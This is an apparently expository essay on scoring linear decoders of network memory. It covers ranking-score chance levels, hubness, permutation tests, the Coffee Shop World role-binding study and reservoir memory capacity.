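A mean score of 0.75 over the held-out stories could mean that the decoder ranked the right name first in half of the stories and guessed in the other half, where guessing scores 0.5 on average. It could also mean that the decoder ranked the right name about 21st of 80 every time. In the first case, the memory holds the name perfectly in some stories and not at all in others, perhaps because the network sometimes overwrites it. In the second, every memory state holds only partial information about the name. A histogram of the ranks distinguishes the two cases.

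Small test sets also make the average noisy. As *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) sets out, a rank drawn at random from 1 to $N$ has variance $(N^2-1)/12$. Dividing by $(N-1)^2$ gives the variance of one story's score, and dividing again by the number of stories $n$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\frac{N+1}{12\,(N-1)\,n}$$

Pereira and colleagues used this formula for their significance tests. With 80 candidates and 20 stories, the standard error is 0.065, so a decoder that ranks the candidates at random will score above 0.61 about one time in twenty.

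Chen and colleagues had six roles and six memory components, which gives 36 scores at every time step. If all 36 were at chance, about two would still exceed 0.61. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by 36, which raises the cutoff score to about 0.70.

Recording more time steps helps less than it seems to, because recordings from the same story are often near copies and their scores are far from independent. Scoring 20 stories at ten steps each gives 200 scores, and the formula with $n = 200$ gives a standard error of 0.021, which is too small. Pereira and colleagues had a similar problem with sentences from the same passage, and cautiously counted passages instead.

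A high average can mislead for a different reason. Imagine a network that adds up the vectors of all six names in a story and keeps only the sum. Nothing in its memory marks anyone as the poet. A ridge decoder trained to find the poet does the best it can, which is to predict the sum divided by six, because each of the six names is equally likely to be the right one. The prediction is equally similar to all six, so the poet ties with five other names at the top of the list. The average of ranks 1 to 6 is 3.5, and the score is

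$$1 - \frac{2.5}{79} \approx 0.97$$

The decoders for the other five roles would also score 0.97. With random vectors of 50 numbers, accidental overlaps would cause about one outside name to rank above the poet, lowering the score to about 0.95. That is still high enough to be mistaken for near-perfect storage of who did what.

Ranking the poet's name only among the names in the same story fixes this. The sum then scores 0.5 on average, and only a memory that links names to roles can do better. With six candidates and 20 stories, the standard error at chance is 0.076, so the smaller candidate set loses little precision. Both scores are worth reporting, because ranking among all words tests whether the name is in memory, while ranking within the story tests whether the decoder can identify the name's role.

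### Choosing the candidates

The ranking score depends less on the number of candidates than most scores do. Berrendorf and colleagues point out that a mean rank of 10 might be excellent among a million candidates but is about what guessing achieves among 20. On the ranking score, chance is 0.5 in both cases, but the score still depends on how hard the wrong candidates are to tell from the right one.

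Pereira and colleagues measured that effect with a pairwise test, in which the decoder must match two scans to two sentences. In their first sentence experiment, the same predictions from the same decoder gave an accuracy of 0.81 when the sentences were on different topics, 0.70 when they came from different passages on the same topic, and 0.68 when they came from the same passage.

The gap is wider in *Brain decoding* (Benchetrit, Banville and King, 2023), which used a neural network to identify which photograph a person was looking at from magnetic recordings of the brain. The right photograph was among the top five about 70% of the time when the candidates were 200 photographs from 200 different categories. With 2,400 candidates, 12 from each category, the figure was about 13%. Chance fell too, from 2.5% to 0.21%, but the larger set also required the decoder to distinguish photographs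 within a category. A decoder that always recognised the category and nothing else would score 100% on the small set and 42% on the large one. Its ranking score on the large set would be 0.998, which would barely reflect its inability to tell one dog from another.

Ranking names against every word in the vocabulary is an easy mistake when scoring a memory probe. In Chen and colleagues' behavioural tests, 48 of up to 80 candidate words were fillers, such as names, and most of the others were frame words like "begin". A decoder that could tell fillers from frame words, but not one filler from another, would score 0.70. Random word vectors mostly prevent this because the fillers' vectors have nothing in common, but in vectors learned from text, names resemble each other.

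### When chance is not 0.5

The chance level is 0.5 if a decoder with no information ranks the candidates at random. Real decoders don't rank them at random, because they also learn which answers were common in training. If the memory is useless, a ridge decoder's safest prediction is the average of the training targets, which is closer to some candidates than to others.

This can raise the chance score. Suppose the poet is always one of the same six names, each equally often, in both training and test stories. The average target is then an equal mixture of the six, so those names take roughly the first six places among 80 candidates. A decoder that ignores the memory therefore scores about 0.95, by the same arithmetic as for the network that stored only a sum.

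With unseen answers, the effect is reversed. Suppose each of 100 stories has a poet with a new random name, the researcher trains on 80, and all 100 names are candidates. The average includes the training names, so they tend to be slightly closer to it than names from the test stories. For vectors of 50 numbers, a training name is closer than an unseen one about 71% of the time. The correct answer is always unseen, so its expected score is about 0.33. A decoder fitted to a useless memory adds random errors to the average, so its chance level would be between 0.33 and 0.5. Leaving the training names out of the candidate set returns the chance level to 0.5.

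Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni (2015), in *Hubness and Pollution*, found this bias in a system that labels photographs by mapping image features linearly to word vectors. None of the test photographs showed anything named by a training label. When about 75% of the 5,100 candidates were training labels, the system's first choice was a training label 88% of the time. With 200,000 candidates, training labels made up only about 2% of the list but 18% of the first choices, which is much stronger evidence of bias.

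They also tried removing the training labels from the list, and accuracy rose from 1.9% to 6.7%. But this cut the list to about a fifth of its size, so the accuracy expected from guessing rose proportionally more, about fivefold.

Leave-one-out testing has a similar problem. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied data with two classes. Holding out one example makes its class slightly rarer in the training set, so a model that leans towards the training average is biased against the correct class. On random data, penalised logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5.

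Austin and colleagues computed that figure by pooling predictions from many separately trained models. A memory probe's ranking score compares candidates within a single prediction, but the bias can still affect it. For example, if 60 stories feature six poets ten times each, and the poets' name vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, leaving out a story about Chris leaves nine about Chris and ten about each of the others. The average target then ranks "chris" last, and the same happens to every other poet when one of their stories is left out. A decoder that predicts the average would score 0. The bias is also worse for models that shrink their predictions more, so it can lead to choosing too small a $\lambda$. Holding out one story per poet at a time avoids the bias.

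The chance score also rises when the researcher takes the best of several ranks. Pereira and colleagues scored each sentence by its best-ranked content word out of a vocabulary of about 30,000. The median score was 0.96, but random rankings gave medians of 0.86 and 0.88 in the two experiments. The median of the best of five random scores is $0.5^{1/5} \approx 0.87$.

### Hubs

Some candidates, called hubs, rank near the top for many predictions, whatever the right answer is. Hubs are common in high-dimensional spaces, and regression makes the problem worse. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, fitted a linear map from English to Italian word vectors using 5,000 word pairs, then looked up 1,500 new words among 200,000 Italian candidates by cosine similarity. When they searched with the true Italian vectors, no candidate appeared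 in the top 20 for more than 11 words. With the predicted vectors, the worst hubs appeared in 40 or more top-20 lists. The system translated "backwardness" as one of the hubs, the date "11/09/2002". A ridge penalty did not solve the problem.

Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, traced hubs to the direction of the regression. They ranked candidates by ordinary (Euclidean) distance instead of cosine similarity. The squared distance between a prediction $x$ and a candidate $y$ is

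$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot y$$

Only the last term depends on whether $x$ and $y$ match. If predictions average to zero, the last term also averages to zero, and candidates with short vectors are closer to the typical prediction than candidates with long ones. Regression makes this worse because, with or without a penalty, it pulls predictions towards zero, which shrinks $x \cdot y$ but leaves the differences in $\lVert y\rVert^2$ unchanged.

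They solved this by fitting the regression backwards. They predicted the data from each candidate label, rather than the label's vector from the data, and looked for the candidate whose prediction came closest to the actual data. The shrinkage then applies to the candidates, and differences in their lengths matter less.

Shigeto and colleagues tested both directions on three kinds of task. For the first, they generated 10,000 random vectors of 3,000 numbers and projected each into two spaces of 300 dimensions. They trained on 8,000 of the pairs and tested on the other 2,000. The second task was translating words from six languages into English. They used 80% of a dictionary for training and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over four random splits. In the third, they trained on photographs of 40 kinds of animal and tested on ten others. To measure hubs, they counted how many times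 each candidate came first and calculated the skewness of those counts, which is large when a few candidates come first very often.

| Task | Correct answer first, usual direction | Correct answer first, reversed | Skewness, usual direction | Skewness, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 13.8% | 87.6% | 24.19 | 0.46 |
| Czech to English | 0.7% | 31.5% | 50.29 | 11.91 |
| German to English | 0.4% | 21.6% | 43.00 | 12.49 |
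| French to English | 0.3% | 36.6% | 67.79 | 2.56 |
| Russian to English | 0.2% | 21.9% | 95.05 | 4.28 |
| Japanese to English | 0.2% | 31.9% | 62.12 | 5.15 |
| Hindi to English | 2.9% | 31.1% | 23.75 | 10.45 |
| Animal photographs | 22.6% | 41.3% | 2.61 | 0.08 |

Reversing the fit helped on every task, often by a large margin. But the results don't carry over directly to a probe scored by cosine similarity, which ignores the candidates' lengths. If all candidates have length 1, as in the coffee-shop study, distance and cosine similarity rank them in the same order, and the mechanism that Shigeto and colleagues describe can't occur. Using distance may explain much of their very low accuracy in the usual direction. Dinu and colleagues also fitted ridge regression in that direction but used cosine similarity, and they translated 27.7% of words correctly, though with different languages and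 data.

Dinu and colleagues showed that cosine similarity does not remove all hubs. The remaining hubs tend to point in the same direction as the average vector. The researchers reduced the effect of these hubs by reversing the search. For each candidate, they ranked all the predictions by similarity, and then they chose the candidate for which the current prediction ranked highest. A hub is similar to everything, so any one prediction seldom ranks near the top of its list. Reversing the search raised accuracy from 27.7% to 37.5%.

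The usual decoder can learn to discount patterns in the memory that vary for reasons unrelated to the poet, such as the name of the emcee. Reversing the regression itself, so that it predicts the memory from the poet's name, removes this ability.

Hubs lower the ranking score much less than they lower accuracy. If one hub always comes first and the correct name always comes second, the decoder never picks the correct name but scores 0.99 among 80 candidates. Counting how often each candidate comes first is a quick way to spot hubs.

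### Measuring chance by permutation

Since so many things can shift the chance level, it is safer to measure it than to assume it is 0.5. A permutation test does this by breaking the link between memory and answer while leaving everything else alone:

1. Shuffle the answers among the training stories, so that most memory states are paired with another story's poet.
2. Refit the decoder, including any cross-validation used to choose $\lambda$.
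3. Score it on the held-out stories, with their true answers and the same candidates.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 999.

If $b$ of the 999 shuffled decoders score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/1000$. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a stricter threshold needs more shuffles. The average shuffled score estimates the chance level. Shuffling doesn't change the average training target or the candidates, so the biases they cause affect the shuffled decoders as well. In the example with six recurring poets, the shuffled decoders would also score far above 0.5, so a real score of 0.95 would not be impressive.

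When a story has several recordings, the shuffle has to give them all the same answer. Shuffling them separately would treat them as independent and make the p-value too small. To test many roles, memory components and time steps together, a researcher can apply the same shuffle of stories to all of them and keep only the highest score from each round. A real score that beats 95% of those maxima is significant after correcting for the number of tests.

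The test takes little compute for ridge regression with a fixed $\lambda$. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers, and the weights depend only on the memory states, so the researcher can reuse them for every shuffle.

The test rules out different explanations depending on what the researcher shuffles. Shuffling answers between stories tests whether the memory is related to the poet's name at all, and a network that stores only the sum of six names would pass easily. To test for roles, a researcher can instead shuffle the six names among the roles within each training story, refit the decoder, and rank the candidates within each test story. This shuffle breaks only the link between name and role, since the memory still contains the right names. For the network that stores a sum, the original decoder would then score no better than the decoders fit to shuffled names.

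### When another measure tells more

The ranking score treats all places alike, so moving the correct answer from second to first counts as much as moving it from 80th to 79th. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) makes the same point about AUC, and prefers measures that stress the top of the list when users look only at the first few results. A network that has to answer "qpoet" is in a similar position because it gives one answer. Top-1 accuracy, the share of stories in which the correct answer comes first, is therefore easier to compare with the network's own accuracy. These imaginary decoders, with 80 candidates, show how far the measures can disagree:

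| Decoder | Ranking score | Correct answer first | Correct answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 1% | 6% |
| Right in half of the stories, guesses in the rest | 0.75 | 51% | 53% |
| Correct answer always 21st | 0.75 | 0% | 0% |
| Recovers only the sum of six names | 0.97 | 17% | 83% |
| Correct answer always second, behind a hub | 0.99 | 0% | 100% |

With a large vocabulary, evaluators can rank the correct answer against a random sample of wrong ones. This leaves the expected ranking score unchanged but distorts top-1 accuracy. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* shows that sampling can even reverse which of two systems looks better, and that with very small samples every measure turns into AUC. For example, the decoder that is right in half of the stories has a top-1 accuracy of 51% on the full list, while one that always ranks the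 correct answer ninth of 80 has 0%. Against a single random wrong answer, their accuracies are 75% and 90%.

Ranking also discards the size of the error, which matters when the target is a quantity such as a running total. A better measure for such targets is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. It is 0 for a decoder that does no better than always predicting the average target, and negative for one that does worse. For vector targets, $R^2$ can make a decoder look much worse than the ranking score does. Suppose every prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the correct name, in 50 dimensions. Even with ideal scaling, $R^2$ is only about 0.04. But a random name reaches 0.2 only about 8% of the time, so the ranking score is 0.92, even though the decoder recovers the content only weakly.

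Mean cosine similarity needs no candidate set, so choosing easy competitors can't raise it. But it is hard to interpret without knowing the number of dimensions, because similarities between random vectors have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.25 in 16 dimensions and 0.03 in 1,024. A similarity of 0.167, the ceiling for the raw-matrix probes in *Constant-Memory Recall*, would be unremarkable for two random vectors in 16 dimensions but very unlikely in 1,024. In vectors learned from text, unrelated words may also have similarities well above zero, so a researcher should subtract the average similarity to the wrong candidates.

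Pairwise accuracy, the matching test that Pereira and colleagues used, has the same chance level as the ranking score, 0.5, but tends to be higher. *Cross-view Brain Decoding* (Oota, Arora and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed scans from 11 of the same participants, again with ridge regression. For words shown with pictures, pairwise accuracy was 0.74 and rank accuracy was 0.65. Pairwise accuracy is higher partly because each decision uses two predictions, whose errors partly cancel. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, this alone would raise 0.65 to about 0.71. The pairwise test also cancels the advantage of hubs, because each candidate counts once in the right pairing and once in the wrong one. A pairwise accuracy from one study is therefore not comparable with a ranking score from another, even though both run from 0 to 1.

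## An experiment that decodes story fillers from hidden state and external memory

The coffee-shop study compares what ridge decoders can recover from the memories of four networks with the questions those networks can answer. Chen, Lu and colleagues first reported only the networks' answers, in *Generalized Schema Learning by Neural Networks* (2018), and then added the decoders in *Learning to Apply Schematic Knowledge to Novel Instances* (2019). The journal version of 2021 replaced one of the networks with a closely related one and averaged the decoding scores over three training runs. The versions mostly agree.

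The stories come from Coffee Shop World, a program by the Princeton Computational Memory Lab that represents a plot as a path through a graph of scenes. Each scene has fixed words, called the frame, and gaps, called roles. The names and items that go in the gaps are called fillers. For example, the scene "emcee_intro [Emcee] [Poet]" needs two names. The program can write proper sentences, but the networks received a version with only one frame word per scene. There are six roles: subject, friend, emcee, poet, drink and dessert. Chen and colleagues count 24 possible plots and 112 ways to pair a plot with a question that can be answered from it.

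The main experiment used newly drawn fillers in every story, in both training and testing, because networks trained on only a few fillers could not answer with new ones. In two preliminary experiments with six fillers per role in training, all four networks could answer questions about new stories with familiar fillers, but their accuracy with unfamiliar fillers was 0%. This was below the 2% expected from guessing because they always answered with a filler from training.

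A referee in PeerJ's *Review History* (2021) objected that even the newly drawn fillers are not really new, since each of the 50 input units was probably part of fillers for every role during training. That limits the study's claims about generalisation. It matters less for the decoding, which only requires names that the network can't predict.

### What the networks could answer

All four networks had 50 hidden units and trained on all six questions at once. The plain recurrent network and the LSTM had no external memory. The third network added a matrix of fast weights, and the fourth was a "reduced" Neural Turing Machine with an LSTM controller. The original design by Graves and colleagues could shift from one memory slot to the next, but Chen and colleagues removed this ability because they reasoned that a network that has learned how the stories work shouldn't need it. The journal version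 instead used a differentiable neural computer (DNC), a later, similar design.

The fast-weights network and the network with slots learned to answer all six questions. The LSTM learned only the subject question, and the plain network learned none of them reliably.

The LSTM seems to have found an easy answer early in training and kept giving it. Chen and colleagues wrote that its hidden state is "not enough to retain additional fillers", but their earlier results suggest that lack of room was not the problem. An LSTM could learn the poet question if it trained on nothing else. If it learned the poet question first and then trained on both the poet and subject questions, it could answer both, but if it learned the subject question first, it never learned the poet question. When an LSTM trained on all six questions made a mistake, it nearly always gave the subject's name.

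Making the LSTM bigger, with 2,500 hidden units or three layers, did little to change this: accuracies were 0.25 to 0.30. A network that always outputs the subject would be right for 24 of the 112 combinations, an accuracy of 0.21.

If a network answers every question with the subject's name, nothing in its training rewards it for keeping the other names. A low decoding score for the poet may therefore result from the network's failure to learn the poet question rather than cause it. Training affects what the hidden state keeps. When Chen and colleagues trained networks on the subject question alone, the plain network and the LSTM both learned it, and the subject stayed decodable from their hidden states while the scores for the other roles dropped substantially.

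### Decoding scores from word to word

Chen and colleagues fitted their decoders to 80 stories that shared one plot, then plotted the average ranking score on the other 20 after each word, with one curve per role. The fillers are random, so nothing in the story predicts a filler before it appears. The early part of each curve should therefore be at chance, which makes it a useful check on the procedure.

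In the hidden states, a filler's score peaks when the filler appears and then falls as more words come in. The main exception is the subject. In the fast weights and the buffer, the score also rises when the filler appears, but stays high until the query.

| Network | Questions learned | Hidden state at the query | External memory at the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | None reliably | Near chance in the preprint; subject decodable in the journal version | None |
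| LSTM | Subject | Subject decodable | None |
| Fast weights | All six | Scores have fallen, except for the subject | All six decodable |
| Reduced Neural Turing Machine, or DNC | All six | Similar to the LSTM | All six decodable |

Chen and colleagues infer that the two successful networks store fillers in their external memory, and that the controller acts as "a conduit" that receives each filler and moves it there. The low scores for the hidden state are important to this argument because the network must get the answer from one of the two memories when the query arrives. If the answer is not in the hidden state, it must come from the external memory.

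That argument is not convincing, because the low scores don't prove that the hidden state lacked the answer. A linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly. The researchers also recorded only one vector of 50 numbers per step for each controller, but an LSTM controller has two, the hidden state and the cell state. A filler could be in the one they did not record.

The same decoders could also test another prediction of the conduit account. In a fast-weights network, the output layer takes the hidden state as its input, so the name that answers the question has to reappear there once the network has processed the query. A decoder should therefore recover the poet poorly from the hidden state just before "qpoet" and well just after it, while still recovering the friend and the emcee poorly.

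Chen and colleagues suggest that the subject's high score at the end may be due to its fixed place as the second word of every story. But the subject's name also recurs. In the story about Alice, Bob and Chris, "alice" appears five times, "bob" three times and "chris" once. The last scene is "end alice", so only padding separates the subject's name from the query. A hidden state that only retained recent words for a while would produce the same curve. Ending the stories with a scene that names someone else would show which explanation is right.

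### Which slots the network writes to and reads from

For the networks with a buffer, Chen and colleagues also examined the controller's write and read weights for each slot. For every test story, they recorded which slot had the largest write weight when each filler arrived and which slot had the largest read weight when the query arrived.

The network tended to write fillers for different roles to different slots. To answer a question about a role, it tended to read from the slots where it had written that role's fillers. Chen and colleagues call this a location-based strategy, in which a name's location in memory identifies it as the poet's.

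This is better evidence for storage by role than the decoding scores are, because the test set covered all the plots and not just one. But the analysis compares two distributions pooled over many stories, so it does not show that the network read the right slot in each story. It also covers only the largest weight at each step, and a weight shows where the network wrote but not what it wrote. A stricter version would find the slot that received the poet's name in each story, then check that nothing overwrote it and that the network read it when "qpoet" arrived. A decoder fitted to that slot alone could then test whether the name was there.

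Each slot has only 20 numbers, while a filler has 50, so a single slot can't hold a complete linear copy. The ranking score can still be near 1. Twenty linear measurements of a random 50-number vector preserve about 40% of its squared length, so the best reconstruction has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$ with the original. Its similarities to unrelated fillers average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the right filler would nearly always rank first.

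### When role and position coincide

The decoding stories all followed one plot, so each role always fell in the same place. In the plot about Alice, Bob and Chris, the poet is always the seventh word. A decoder for the poet is therefore also a decoder for the seventh word, and its score can't show whether the memory stores the role or the position. A memory that recorded the incoming words in order would give high scores for all six roles. Ranking the answer only among the names in its own story would expose a memory that holds the names in a jumble, but not one that records them in order, because that memory does keep the names apart.

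The two successful networks answered questions about many plots, and most roles change position from plot to plot, so the networks can't have relied on fixed positions alone. But they might have stored only the story's words and worked out who the poet was when the question came, by searching memory for "poet_performs" and taking the next word.

Another test by Chen and colleagues seems relevant here. They trained networks on a single fixed sequence of scenes with 1,000 possible fillers, kept each filler out of one role during training, and then tested it only in that role. The fast-weights network and the network with slots scored 100%, which rules out memorised links between particular fillers and roles. But because the sequence never changed, a network could have scored 100% by learning word positions, such as that the poet is the ninth word.

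The researchers also tested the networks on a shuffled version of that sequence, with the last four words moved to the beginning so that every name came exactly four words later than in training. The frame words around the names stayed the same, yet no network consistently succeeded. A PeerJ referee, commenting on shuffled stories in the first draft, called such a failure "a clear indication of failing to perform role-binding". The result at least suggests that these networks learned to track position. It is weaker evidence about the networks in the decoding experiment, because those had trained on varied plots and had to cope with names that moved.

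A better decoding test would use several plots. The friend's name first appears as the fifth, eighth or tenth word, not counting padding, depending on whether the subject orders a drink and finds it too expensive. A researcher could fit a decoder for the friend to stories where the name comes fifth or tenth, then test it on stories where the name comes eighth, using recordings made before the name appears again. They could fit a second decoder to the eighth word whatever its role, which is the friend in one plot and the poet in another. If the memory is organised by role, the first decoder should work on the new plots, and if it is organised by position, the second should.

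*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) describes a similar comparison, using networks that read a sequence of digits and then reproduce it. The researchers approximate a network's encoding by a sum of products, each combining a digit with a vector for its role. They compare how well this approximation fits when the role is the digit's position from the left, its position from both ends, or its place in a tree.

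Comparing explanations in this way is worthwhile because one based on position can seem complete on simple material. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports an example from language models, which can retrieve a word that the text has grouped with another. Earlier work explained this by the group's position, but that explanation works only for two or three groups and does not generalise. The paper proposes two additional mechanisms, one that finds the group through the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer.

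### Comparing memories of unequal size

The fast weights and the buffer each supply about fifty times as many features as a hidden state. Brain-imaging researchers have also had to compare decoding from sources of different sizes. Sandberg, Andersen and Overgaard (2014), in *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research*, describe a study of perceived motion. Decoding from the motion region MT+ was as accurate as decoding from earlier visual areas only when the researchers took the same number of voxels (the small volumes that make up a brain scan) from each. Sandberg and colleagues also warn that a stronger average signal raises accuracy even if the region is no more specific in what it responds to. In *Neural correlates of kinematic features of passive finger movement*, accuracy tended to be higher for regions with a radius of 8 mm than for those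 with a radius of 5 mm.

In the coffee-shop study, the held-out stories prevent the larger memories from scoring well by merely fitting the training stories. A small memory can still be at a disadvantage when there are only 80 stories to fit. If a hidden state divided its 50 numbers equally among the six names, each name would get about eight. With unlimited stories, a decoder's prediction would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.41 with the right name, and the ranking score would be about 0.99. With 80 stories, the decoder has to estimate 50 weights for each number it predicts, and the errors in those weights obscure most of the signal. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 and $\lambda$ is 1.0, the score drops to roughly 0.75. The hidden states may therefore forget less than their falling curves suggest. More stories would settle this, and they are easy to produce because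 a program writes them.

Using a single $\lambda$ also distorts the comparison, but choosing one for each component by cross-validation would mostly fix this. Size is harder to equalise. One approach is to cut every memory down to the size of the smallest. *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* did this with eight brain regions whose average sizes ranged from 255 to 1,802 voxels. For each participant, the researchers kept only as many voxels in each region as the smallest one had, choosing those that responded most reliably to the stimulus. For the fast weights, a researcher could keep the 50 directions that vary most across the training stories. But this changes the question from whether the memory contains the name to how densely the memory stores information.

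Chen and colleagues had already trained a large LSTM that allows a fairer comparison, because its 2,500 hidden units match the number of entries in the fast-weights matrix. If decoders found only the subject in its hidden units as well, the number of features could not explain why decoding from the matrix worked better.

### Automatic storage and the missing lesion

The claim that the networks *learn* to store fillers in external memory is weaker for fast weights than for the buffer. Ba and colleagues point out that a network with fast weights doesn't have to learn when and where to write, as the controller of a slot buffer does, because the network adds every hidden state to the fast-weights matrix automatically. With their usual decay factor of 0.95, a stored hidden state keeps about 36% of its strength after 20 words.

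Some algebra shows why a linear decoder can read these traces. Suppose the hidden state after the poet's name is $h = c + z$, where $c$ comes from the frame and $z$ from the fillers. The network then adds to the matrix a multiple of

$$hh^T = cc^T + cz^T + zc^T + zz^T$$

In stories with the same plot, $c$ is the same, so the first term is constant and the next two are linear in $z$. A linear decoder can recover the filler from those two terms. Other roles have a different $c$, which helps the decoder tell their fillers apart. None of this requires training, so a fast-weights network with random weights might produce much the same high, flat curves. Chen and colleagues did not probe an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the score comes from the design alone.

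Automatic storage may be why external memory helps. Another referee in PeerJ's review argued that the successful networks store filler vectors unchanged, without distorting them towards what was typical in training. The networks would then mainly learn how to retrieve the right filler.

Chen and colleagues addressed this point in the journal version. They trained networks on fillers whose even-numbered entries tended to be high for three of the roles and low for the other three, then replaced the filler in question with zeros. The fast-weights network's answers leaned towards the typical filler for that role, but the DNC's did not. So the fast-weights network had learned something about typical fillers, though it may have stored that knowledge in its ordinary weights rather than in the matrix.

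The researchers also did not disable either external memory to see whether the answers got worse. Both the preprint and the journal version list such lesions as future work. Erasing the buffer just before the query would test whether the network needs it. Swapping the poet's slot between two stories would be a more precise test, because if the network looks up the poet there, it should answer each question with the other story's poet.

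## What an untrained recurrent network already remembers

Chen and colleagues did not probe an untrained network, so their scores can't show how much training contributed. A recurrent network with random weights already holds its recent inputs in a form that a linear readout can recover. *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) based echo state networks on this property, and engineers have used it for decades in what is now called reservoir computing. The reservoir is the random network, and its weights stay fixed, so a good readout from it can't be evidence that the network learned to store anything.

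### How random weights hold the past

The simplest case is a linear network that reads one number at a time. In this literature $x_t$ stands for the state and $z_t$ for the input, so the update is $x_t = A x_{t-1} + C z_t$, with a random matrix $A$ and a random vector $C$. Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$x_t = C z_t + AC\, z_{t-1} + A^2C\, z_{t-2} + \dots$$

Each past input appears once in the network's state, multiplied by its own vector. With random recurrent weights, these vectors point in different directions. A readout can therefore recover one input, even though the network is untrained, if its weights respond to that input's vector and cancel the others.

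The eigenvalues of $A$ must be smaller than 1 in magnitude, or old inputs would never fade. A similar condition applies to nonlinear networks. Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman (2025) explain in *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* that if every update brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor, a difference made long ago shrinks geometrically. The influence of the starting state fades, and recent inputs dominate.

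### Memory capacity

Memory capacity measures how well a linear readout can recover an input from $\tau$ steps ago. For independent inputs with mean zero, the capacity at lag $\tau$ is

$$MC_\tau = 1 - \frac{\min_w E\left[(z_{t-\tau} - w^T x_t)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(z_t)}$$

A network's memory capacity at a given lag is the share of the past input's variance that the best linear readout recovers. This equals the probe's $R^2$ with unlimited data and no ridge penalty. The total capacity is the sum over all lags. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) trace this measure to work by Jaeger in 2002 in their paper *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*.

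A single unit with the update $x_t = a x_{t-1} + z_t$ shows how it works. If the inputs have variance 1, the state has variance $1/(1-a^2)$, and its covariance with the input from $\tau$ steps ago is $a^\tau$. The best readout therefore recovers

$$MC_\tau = \frac{(a^\tau)^2}{1/(1-a^2)} = (1-a^2)\,a^{2\tau}$$

With $a = 0.9$, the capacity is 0.19 at lag 0 and about 0.023 at lag 10. The capacities at all lags sum to exactly 1, whatever the value of $a$. With $a = 0.5$, the capacity at lag 0 rises to 0.75, but almost nothing is left at lag 10. With $a = 0.99$, it is about 0.02 at lag 0 and 0.016 at lag 10, so the unit retains information for much longer, but no single input can be recovered well.

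Even a small capacity can produce a high ranking score. Suppose 50 of these units, with $a = 0.9$, each take one of the 50 numbers in a word vector as input, and every word is a new random vector. Eight words after "chris", the capacity is 0.035. The state then has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.19 with "chris", which gives a ranking score of about 0.83 against names that are not in the story. The network reaches this score without any training and without identifying the poet. If the ranking used names from the story instead, "chris" would tend to rank below any name that came later.

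Jaeger showed that the total capacity of a network with $N$ units can't exceed $N$. We can see why by treating each random quantity as a vector whose squared length is its variance, which makes independent inputs perpendicular. The signals that a linear readout can produce from $N$ units fill a space of at most $N$ dimensions. If the inputs have variance 1, $MC_\tau$ is the squared length of an input's projection onto that space. Because the inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1, these squared lengths add up to at most $N$. The argument doesn't depend on how the network produces its state, so the bound also covers nonlinear and trained networks.

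If each word is made of 50 independent random numbers, the shares of all past words that a probe can recover from a 50-unit hidden state add up to at most 1, or one word's worth of content. For flattened fast weights with 2,500 entries, the total could reach 50. A random linear network generally reaches the maximum already, so training can't raise the total, but it can change which words the state keeps.

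### Why measured capacity falls short

Gonon and colleagues proved that the capacity of a linear network with independent inputs equals the number of linearly independent vectors among $C, AC, \dots, A^{N-1}C$. If the weights come from continuous random distributions, all $N$ vectors are linearly independent with probability 1. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024) point out in *Memory of recurrent networks* that almost every random linear network therefore has the full capacity $N$, and that looking for a design with more is pointless. Published measurements often differ from this result. For example, Singh and colleagues put the capacity of random sparse reservoirs at about $0.6N$ in practice.

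Ballarin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to numerical errors, which can go in either direction. Estimates from simulated data tend to be too high. In a finite sample, every past input correlates slightly with the state by chance, and squaring these correlations makes them all positive. The resulting bias is roughly $N/(T-\tau)$ at each lag, where $T$ is the length of the simulation. With 100 units and 10,000 steps, the bias is about 0.01 per lag, but over 500 lags it adds about 5 to a true capacity of 100. With 1,000 steps, it would add about 69. Scoring a probe on held-out sequences removes this bias, because chance correlations in the training data don't carry over.

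Calculating the capacity from the weights instead tends to give values that are too low. To distinguish $z_{t-1}$ from $z_t$, a readout can use only the part of $AC$ that is perpendicular to $C$. For each older input, it can use only the part of that input's vector that is perpendicular to the vectors of all newer inputs. Ballarin and colleagues found that after $k$ steps, the length of this part is close to the product of the sizes of $A$'s $k$ largest eigenvalues. For a typical random matrix, this length shrinks much faster than the inputs fade. With 100 units and eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius 0.9, it is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ after 50 steps and $3 \times 10^{-25}$ after 99. Decay by a factor of 0.9 per step would leave $3 \times 10^{-5}$ after 99 steps.

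The capacity formula requires the inverse of the state's covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues shrink roughly with the squares of these lengths. Such a matrix is ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in it cause huge errors in its inverse. Standard software can't distinguish eigenvalues below about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ from zero. In the example, the squared length falls below that limit after about 60 inputs, so a naive calculation would find a capacity near 60 instead of 100. This is close to Singh and colleagues' figure, although the match may be partly luck, since the fraction depends on the number of units.

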